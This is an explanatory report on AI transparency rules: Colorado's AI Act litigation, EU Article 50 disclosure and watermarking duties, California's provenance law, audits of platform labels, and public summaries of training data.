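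In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has also sued California over its training-data law, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court. Accounts of what stopped enforcement differ. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer. Both accounts can be true if the state agreed to the order.

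Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit could also delay the new law. The case was still going in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). But the suit challenges the 2024 Act, and courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot. To stop the new law, xAI would probably have to challenge its notice and explanation requirements.

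The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on groups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes Congress or a court, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law to take effect on 1 January.

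CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the Act since Polis signed it in 2024, and that the new bill had broad support from both parties. Federal pressure may therefore not explain why the replacement drops the duty that the order attacked.

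## The EU duties to announce AI and mark its output

Colorado's notices go to people about whom a company makes a decision. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers more people, including anyone who chats with an AI system, passes certain kinds of camera or comes across AI-made content. Two of its four "transparency obligations" are disclosures about a system that a person is dealing with or exposed to, and the other two concern the provenance of content. The table follows the amended text in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

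| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Main exceptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | Anyone who interacts with the system | Where it is obvious; systems authorised by law to fight crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the system | Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime | 2 August 2026 |
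| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | Anyone who runs a detection tool | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; fighting crime | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | Everyone who sees, hears or reads the content | Fighting crime; text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for; a lighter duty for artistic work | 2 August 2026 |

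One museum could come under all four. Its website has a chatbot for visitors, and cameras at the door of one room sort people into age groups, which is a form of biometric categorisation. Its staff use a video generator to make a film in which a dead painter talks about his work, and a language model to write an article for the website on whether museums should return looted art.

The chatbot's maker must build in a notice that the chatbot is AI, and the museum must put up a notice about the cameras. The makers of the video generator and the language model must mark the film and the article. The museum must also label the film, and must label the article unless someone has properly reviewed it.

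The notice about the cameras can be very short. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Act does not require the museum to say why it uses them, although data protection law may. A notice also does not make a system lawful. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and the ban still applies if an employer puts up a notice.

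Breaking any of the four duties can bring a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Terms that the Commission pinned down

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 clarify much that the article leaves vague. They are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

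A provider doesn't have to announce an AI system if it is "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. In the Commission's view, the museum's supplier can't use this exception on the grounds that everybody now expects a chat window to contain a chatbot, because knowing that chatbots exist is different from recognising one. The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and excludes systems open to the public that might mislead children or elderly people. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers and characters in a single-player game, but not a robot pet that looks very much like a real animal.

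The guidelines also rule out weak notices such as a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", and the statements "this system uses LLMs" and "Services on this website use AI". The last of these is close to the line on the bank's application form. One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to give reminders. Every system must also identify itself as AI when asked what it is.

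Article 50 doesn't mention AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If a teacher's agent emails the museum to book a school visit, the email must include both facts. The second is probably more useful to the museum, which needs to know whom to call if the class doesn't turn up. But Article 50 only requires that people know they are interacting with AI, so a provider could contest the second requirement in court. A provider that cannot predict whom its agent will contact must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the guidance on agents among the additions to the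 Commission's May draft.

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles an "existing" person, place, event or other thing and that people could wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of a person who never lived can be a deepfake. The deployer's intentions don't matter, and content can qualify even if it would mislead only one foreseeable part of the audience, such as children.

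| Deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| A film with a fully AI-generated actor | A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated background |
| An advert in which AI makes the product look better than it is | An advert showing the real car in AI-generated scenery |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's presenters discussing the news | An AI voice for a fictional character, if nobody is misled about who is narrating |
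| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |

These examples, all from the guidelines, clarify the term but also broaden it beyond its ordinary meaning. A court might well find that a person who never lived is not an "existing" person. The museum's painter did live, so the film is a deepfake on either reading. If the film were evidently an artistic work, the museum could disclose its use of AI more discreetly to avoid spoiling it. But the Commission says that when a work is both informative and creative, its informative character always prevails, and the painter is there to teach visitors about his paintings.

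The duty to label applies only to professional deployers, which leaves a large gap. In June, Garina (2026) said in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the draft guidelines might cover individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final guidelines exclude deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media from the deployer's duties. Platforms that only host the content are not deployers either. Article 50 therefore does not require a private person to put a visible label on a fake video of a politician before posting it, although the maker of the video generator must still mark the file.

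### Terms that still depend on the case

Providers don't have to mark text if the system only does "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input. The guidelines exempt grammar correction, translation and transcription, but not summaries. They also exempt "minor stylistic polishing", but not a material change to the style, and a request to make a dull paragraph livelier could be either. The Commission says that whether an alteration is substantial must be assessed case by case, which is hard for a program that handles millions of requests a day. What counts as artistic, and how discreet a label on an artistic work may be, also depend on the case.

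The exception for published text requires a reviewer who knows the subject to at least check the facts, so a spell-check does not count. If a language model makes a substantive change after the curator has approved the museum's article, the exception no longer applies and the museum must label the article.

Article 50 also requires marking and detection to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. In the guidelines, "reliable" means that the tools accurately tell AI-made content from other content under normal conditions, and "robust" means that they still do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Neither definition includes an error rate, so it is unclear how many marked images a detector could miss and still comply. Garina points out that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will have to rely at first on their own tests.

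### The code of practice

Providers and deployers can follow a voluntary code on marking and labelling, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* records that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) says they included all the major AI companies.

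The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) cautions that signing the code is not a safe harbour, since national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods, and the guidelines suggest comparing those methods with the code point by point.

The code's drafters accepted that no single technique meets all four of the Act's quality requirements, so signatories must normally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) lists two optional measures. A provider can store a fingerprint (a condensed description) of each output and compare suspect content with it later. It can also log everything its system generates, though that raises privacy problems.

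Ordinary text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark either. A token is a word or part of a word, and the law firm Paul, Weiss puts 200 tokens at about 150 words. Most social media posts, product reviews and fake comments are shorter than this, so they can lawfully go unmarked. The code's drafters expect that the threshold may fall as the technology improves.

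Signatories must also let people check content for marks. The detection tool must be free and must not retain what people submit. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for large numbers of requests if the tool is expensive to run, but they may not charge regulators, journalists or researchers. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the code restricts less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. A visitor who suspects that a language model wrote the museum's article may therefore have to ask a specialist, such as a journalist, to check. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which say that anyone potentially exposed to the content must have the means to detect it.

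Each provider's detector finds only that provider's watermarks. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious image to one company's tool after another, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Signatories must fix this by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way of routing queries, put a readable marker in the content that shows which detector to use, or join a shared detection service. The second draft of the code required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video, but Freshfields notes that the final version softened this.

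For visible labels, deployers can use the code's free set of EU icons or their own label with the letters "AI". The label on an article goes above or near the headline, and a video needs a label at the start and at regular intervals.

### How signed metadata works

The code doesn't name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC says only C2PA, an open standard for attaching a history to a file, fits the code's description. When the museum's video generator finishes the film, it adds a statement that AI made the film. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the film, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

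If somebody later edits the painter's speech, the hash no longer matches. But anyone can remove the metadata, often by accident, because taking a screenshot or converting a file creates a copy without it. The second layer therefore puts a signal in the pixels, sounds or words themselves.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, introduced the best-known method for watermarking text. The method works because a language model generates one token at a time and usually has several good candidates for the next one.

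1. Before each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list.
2. It gives green tokens a small bonus, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. A detector with the same key later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

A person who has never seen the lists will hit green tokens only by chance. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens and g the number of green ones, the detector calculates

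**z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)**

The top of the fraction is how many more green tokens the text contains than chance would predict. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies. A common threshold is z = 4, which only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.5. A text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. It needs 129, or 64.5%, to reach z = 4. A text of 50 tokens should contain about 25, with a standard deviation of 3.54. It needs 40, or 80%, to reach the same score.

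Now suppose the bonus makes 70% of the model's tokens green.

| Text | Green tokens | z | Detected at z = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 50 tokens | 35 | 2.8 | No |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced by a person | 120 | 2.8 | No |
| 400 tokens, half of them replaced by a person | 240 | 4.0 | Just |

The watermark is equally strong in every case, but 50 tokens are too few to distinguish it from luck. A provider could lower the threshold to z = 2 and catch the short text, but the detector would then wrongly flag about 2% of human writing. (The figures for edited text are slightly generous, because replacing a token also changes the lists for the next one.)

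The subject matters as well as the length, because factual text offers fewer free choices than a story and is therefore harder to mark. If the model is choosing between "large" and "big", and only "big" is green, a bonus that multiplies the odds of a green token by seven raises the share of "big" from 40% to 82%. But after "Rembrandt was born in", the model may be 99% sure of "Leiden". Even if "Leiden" is red and every wrong answer is green, the same bonus raises the chance of a wrong answer only from 1% to about 7%. The model will still nearly always write "Leiden", which will not strengthen the watermark.

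### Claude's watermark and the dispute over quality

On 10 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out how it would meet the marking duty. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that models launched from 2 August watermark all the text they generate, worldwide, and that older models would follow. Image files get C2PA metadata where the platform supports it. Anthropic had not released a public detector and gave no date for one. MIDiA Research wrote on 19 August that Google had also extended its watermarking to text, while OpenAI had yet to announce its method.

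According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Claude's watermark is a secret statistical pattern in word choice. The general idea is the same as a green list, though the formula may differ. In line with the arithmetic above, Anthropic expects the watermark to survive copying and a few edits, but warns that it can fail when a passage is short or factual.

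Some users feared the watermark would make Claude write worse, and TechRadar quoted one of them in its headline, *"I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers"*. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect the meaning, quality or readability of a response. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing.

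A simple green list can introduce errors. In the Leiden example, the bonus makes a wrong answer seven times as likely when "Leiden" isn't green, and reduces errors by less than one percentage point when it is. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. Later methods avoid much of this trade-off by choosing tokens so that, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it.

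The best evidence on how watermarking affects quality comes from Google's method. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had compared nearly 20 million of the Gemini chatbot's replies, with and without a watermark. Users gave both kinds a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about equally often. Google was testing its own product, and such ratings could miss a slight loss of style, but a serious loss of quality would have been hard to miss in a sample that large. The result shows that a text watermark need not noticeably spoil a chatbot's writing, though it can't prove that Claude's watermark is harmless too.

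Stan (2026) makes a stronger complaint in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointing out that Claude's watermark marks text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label. The publisher can do this because the Act makes an exception for editorial review. Proofread text gets marked because the watermark is built into the model, which cannot easily tell a light edit from a new composition.

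### What a mark shows

A detected mark is evidence that a particular company's system produced or processed the content. Anthropic says the signal is not fully conclusive and warns that Claude may not be the original author. For example, a student might write an essay and ask Claude to correct the grammar. If a detector then finds a watermark, the statistics may be sound, with a one-in-30,000 chance of a false alarm. But a university would still be wrong if it accused her of having AI write the essay.

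The absence of a mark proves even less, because the text may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it or used an older model. Someone who wants to avoid marks can also look for a model that doesn't add them. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the Commission only encourages developers who release only a model, not a complete system, to build marking into it, so a person who downloads and runs such a model may get unmarked text.

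A mark or label does not show whether the content is true, whether the system is safe or how the model works. The painter in the museum's film could give the wrong date for his own picture even if the signature, watermark and icon were all correct. Under the guidelines, a label should not influence decisions on whether content is illegal. A labelled deepfake can still be defamatory or infringe copyright.

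Marks are probably most useful to large online platforms, which can scan millions of files automatically. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as election disinformation, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the possible measures. But Article 50 does not require a platform that only hosts content to look for marks, or even to keep them when users upload a file. The Commission can only encourage this. California has gone further and put duties on platforms themselves. Outside audits of labels and detectors give some idea of how well such systems work.

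## Labels and detection tools under California law

California's AI Transparency Act covers only provenance. It requires companies that make image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems produce and to give the public a free tool to check for the mark. It does not require them to reveal anything about how those systems work.

The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. Assembly Bill 853 (2025) postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. Senate Bill 1000 then rewrote the main duties on 30 September 2026, less than two months after they took effect.

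### What the makers of generators must do

If someone in Sacramento uses an AI image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge, the generator must put a hidden mark in the picture, called a latent disclosure, under the current text reproduced in CalMatters (2026). The mark must identify the company, the system and its version, include the date, time and a unique identifier, and show whether the system created the picture or only altered it.

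As far as technically feasible, the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The Act doesn't define "extraordinarily difficult", but metadata alone probably wouldn't meet this standard, since a screenshot removes it.

The Act is clearer than the EU's law about which edits need no mark. It lists these "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes of colour. The EU's law exempts "standard editing" but does not itself list what that covers.

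The company must also provide a free "disclosure verification tool" that accepts a file or a link and shows what the mark contains. The tool only has to recognise content from the company's own system. Until September the Act called this an "AI detection tool", which was too broad a name for a tool that looks for one company's marks.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows how much else changed.

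| | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers of generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users | Makers of any generator that the public can use in California |
| Visible label | The company had to offer users the option | No requirement |
| Checking tool | The company had to make one available | The company can send users to another organisation's tool |
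| Customers who disable the mark | The company had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out | The company has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer, who then has 96 hours to comply or stop |
| Main exemptions | Games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences without user-generated content | Only such games, plus assistive technology for disabled people until 2029 |

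The visible label was weak even before the legislature removed it, because a person who wanted to pass off the bridge picture as real could decline it. The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. But California now has no requirement to put a visible label on a deepfake when someone makes it, whereas the EU requires one from professional deployers.

The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the academics who chaired work on the EU's marking code as calling their rules "aligned" with California's. The two sets of rules are broadly aligned on hidden marks in pictures, video and sound. But California requires no marks in text, so the Act's marking duty doesn't cover a chatbot's text replies.

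A weakness of the licence rules is that they give companies a reason not to check on their customers. A company must act if it knows that an identifiable customer has modified the system so that it no longer complies, but the company doesn't have to monitor customers or investigate.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that went a year without a checking tool would owe about $1.8 million. That could force a small app to close, but it is a tiny expense for the largest AI companies. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit filed under the earlier version over conduct that the new version allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

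### The duties on platforms and camera makers

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large online platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, if the data follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. According to Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, platforms must give people an easy, conspicuous way to find out whether reliable provenance information exists, and must name the AI system or camera involved. They also must not knowingly strip provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible.

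On the same date, the Act begins to apply to websites that offer AI models for download. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the rule as a ban on distributing systems that don't comply. The rule partly closes the gap that Article 50 of the EU AI Act leaves for models released without a complete system. People who already have an unmarked model on their own computers can keep using it.

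From 1 January 2028, makers of recording devices, including cameras, phones and voice recorders, must offer a hidden mark for genuine recordings on new devices and switch it on by default.

Other state laws require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, which is a form of disclosure rather than provenance. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business must tell consumers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and members of licensed professions must say so without being asked in high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice whenever a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, uses a similar test and also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*,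 report that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several more chatbot bills by mid-September. These notices are simpler than provenance marks because people read them during the conversation, so they don't have to survive copying or a change of platform.

### Content that leaves the generator unmarked

For a hidden mark to inform people, the generator must add it, a platform must read it and show a label, and viewers must understand the label, but each of these steps often fails.

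The best survey of the first step is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), in which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators before the duties took effect. They asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks.

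Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) had machine-readable marks. The paper's abstract describes this as "adequate" watermarking, which is generous because five of the 19 marked only some of their images and six relied on metadata alone. Nine systems (18%) could add a visible label, but users could avoid it in five of them, for instance by paying for a subscription. In the other four (8%), every user got the label.

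Eight of the ten systems from companies that used their own models marked their images, a much higher share than among the other systems. But apps that other companies built on the same models often didn't mark theirs. Only two of ten systems on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, produced marked images, although the developers of those models often marked images in their own products. The million-user threshold would have exempted many small apps built on other companies' models, so the legislature had a good reason to remove it.

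Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't rule out undisclosed marks, and companies have since had legal reasons to add marks. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS gathered more recent evidence in August 2026. They looked for detectors at 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and ran 243 tests. They found no dedicated public detector at seven of the companies. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

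Some of the seven may comply now, because SB 1000 lets them rely on another organisation's tool. The errors are harder to excuse. When a company's detector misses a picture from the company's own generator, an outsider can't easily tell whether the generator failed to add the mark or the detector failed to find it, but the public gets the same wrong impression either way. The Act requires companies to collect users' feedback on how well the tool works, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

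### Marks that platforms lose or ignore

Indicator has twice tested what happens when marked content reaches social media. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool.

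For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved, according to Indicator.

Much of the failure came from companies using different formats. IPTC explains that Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google recorded it using different versions of the C2PA metadata standard. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the ordinary field, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the ordinary field and OpenAI's version of C2PA, but not Google's. Each platform therefore recognised content from two of the three companies, which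 fits the 67% they both scored.

If the person in Sacramento had made the bridge picture with Google's tool, LinkedIn would have labelled it but Pinterest would not. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats. California's 2027 rule should also help, because both formats come from established standards bodies and platforms will find it hard to justify reading only one. The rule will help less when a picture has lost its metadata. A private watermark might survive in the pixels, but a platform could argue that the watermark doesn't follow a "widely adopted" specification and that platforms have no duty to look for it.

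These audits used content from well-known generators, and the tester wasn't trying to hide its origin. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* better reflects what happens to misleading content. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined samples of posts from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. The AI-made misinformation posts they identified had drawn about 34 million views, and only 16.5% of those posts had a visible label. The count doesn't show whether the generators never marked the content, someone removed the marks, or the platforms ignored them.

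Even when a platform adds a label, people may not see it. For a master's thesis, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) analysed more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags. On TikTok, creators had added most of the labels themselves, and many videos that needed a label under TikTok's own rules had none. YouTube Shorts used labels more often, but frequently on videos that didn't need them, and usually in a description that viewers have to open. The 2027 duty to make the information "conspicuous" should rule out placing labels there, though how prominent the information must be is still open to argument.

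### What viewers make of a label

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which many people seem to have read the label "AI-generated" as a sign that a post was false. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA and elsewhere presented the study at the CHI conference in 2026.

The researchers showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 simulated social media posts. Half had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and in each half six posts made a true claim and six a false one. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-made image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Everyone judged whether each claim was true.

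| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| AI-made image, false claim | People were better at rejecting it |
| AI-made image, true claim | People were less likely to believe it |
| Human-made image, false claim | People were more likely to believe it |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear effect |

The benefit in the first row was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The third row is more worrying because people seem to have taken a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, which helps anyone who posts a real photograph with a false caption.

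To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers calculated a sensitivity score:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, F is the share of false claims she believes, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who believes half of the true claims scores 0.47 if she also believes 32% of the false ones, and 0.41 if she believes 34%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the study gives no sign that labels make them better at it.

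People in the study kept relying on labels even when a third of them were wrong. A forger who strips the mark from the bridge picture may therefore both avoid the label and benefit from the trust people place in unlabelled images. Even so, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

The participants knew that their task was to spot false claims, so they were probably more alert than people scrolling through a feed. The study also didn't measure sharing. In earlier experiments reviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Li and Yang found that labels on AI-written text had no significant effect on whether people intended to share it, and Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs and found no effect on engagement. Kuipers compared real videos and found mostly negligible differences in likes, comments and shares. Labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views,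 but this may be because popular creators label more. On this evidence, a law that relies on labels probably won't do much to slow the spread of fakes.

California's Act does little about misunderstanding. The hidden mark must distinguish created from altered content, which could lead to more precise labels, but no provision requires platforms to explain that AI-made content is not necessarily false. The camera rule may eventually help when someone posts an old photograph, such as one of a real bridge collapse, as today's news. The camera's mark will include the date, so a viewer who checks it can see that the picture is old. But a viewer who sees only that a real camera took the picture may trust the false caption more.

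## Public summaries of training data

Two laws require companies to tell the public what data they trained their AI systems on. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, in addition to preparing non-public documentation. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites.

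Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text from the web, and four people have questions about the training data. A cookery writer wants to know whether the company copied the 400 recipes on her website. A man with diabetes described his symptoms on a public forum under his own name, and wonders whether the chatbot was trained on his posts. A researcher suspects that the chatbot passed a medical exam because the questions were in its training data. A regulator has heard that the company collected text from websites that had opted out.

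### What the summaries must cover

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI released since the start of 2022, including free services, and has no exemption for small companies. It does exempt systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government. The table follows the twelve topics as described by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

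| AB 2013 topic | Who could use the answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | The cookery writer, to see which collections might include her site |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | The researcher, to see whether the company sought out medical text |
| Number of data points, in ranges or estimates | The researcher, to compare the scale of different models |
| Types of data points | The researcher, to see whether they include exam questions |
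| Whether the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain | The cookery writer, as a sign that the company used protected work |
| Whether the company bought or licensed the data | The cookery writer, to see whether it paid anyone |
| Whether the data includes personal information | The man with diabetes, though only in general terms |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | The regulator, to decide whether to ask about privacy |
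| Cleaning and other processing, and the reasons for it | The regulator, to see whether the company claims to have filtered anything out |
| When the company collected the data, and whether it still does | The cookery writer, who can rule out recipes she published later |
| When it first used the data | The researcher, to compare with the date of the exam |
| Whether it used synthetic data | The researcher, to see whether the model learned from AI output |

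The European Commission published a six-page template for the EU summary on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's sections.

| Part of the EU template | Who could use the answer |
|---|---|
| Provider, model and broad types of data | All four, to know whom to contact about which model |
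| Public datasets | The researcher, who can download a named dataset and search it for the exam |
| Private datasets | The cookery writer, to see whether the company licenses other people's work |
| Websites the company scraped | The cookery writer and the man with diabetes, who can look for her site and his forum |
| User data | Customers who want to know whether the company trained on their conversations |
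| Synthetic and other data | The researcher, to see which other models supplied training text |
| Respect for copyright opt-outs, and removal of illegal content | The regulator, as a claim to check |

The part on scraped websites is the most specific in either law. A provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized firms must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A big health forum would almost certainly appear, but the cookery writer's site might not, even if the provider had scraped it.

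### How much detail is enough

AB 2013 doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, and the attorney general had issued no guidance by January, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A company could give a high-level summary by describing its main source as "large collections of public web pages", or by naming the collections, giving the months in which it gathered them and saying how many pages it kept.

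An early version of California's AB 2013 was stricter than the final text. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed required a description of each dataset, including sample values. By the time the bill reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required only a high-level summary of the datasets together, with their size in "general ranges". The final text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires "a description of the types of data points" but no samples.

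*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces these changes to objections about trade secrets, vague definitions and technical feasibility. Lobbyists also objected to the phrase "but not limited to" before the list of topics, but it stayed in the law. AB 2013 therefore sets neither a clear minimum nor a maximum for the amount of detail.

The phrase "sufficiently detailed" is also vague. According to a recital of the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The template largely defines how much detail is sufficient, but many of its fields are free text, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers filled them in so differently that the summaries were hard to compare.

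### What companies posted in California

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted summaries by January 2026. OpenAI's short summary lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, uses similarly broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to Gemini. According to Shen and colleagues, Anthropic's summary is the most detailed and tries to cover every topic, including some information on how the company acquired and processed data, but none of the summaries is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

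The differences are clearest on personal information. For Microsoft, the table uses the Phi-4 model's data card, which resembles the EU template.

| Company | What it published about personal information |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It takes steps to reduce the amount in its datasets, and users can opt out of having their data used |
| Google | Some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both |
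| Microsoft | It "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" |

Google's answer is the most direct, but it covers so many products that the man with diabetes learns only that some Google service used somebody's data. OpenAI implies that personal information remains but does not say so. Microsoft was answering a question about public data, and any company that obeyed the law could give the same answer.

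### What the EU assessment found

Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 checks for EU training data summaries. For example, one check is whether the provider filled in its name, and another is whether it filled in its contact details. Each check earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and important checks have more weight. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score, and checks on accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score. One researcher graded each document and another verified the grades.

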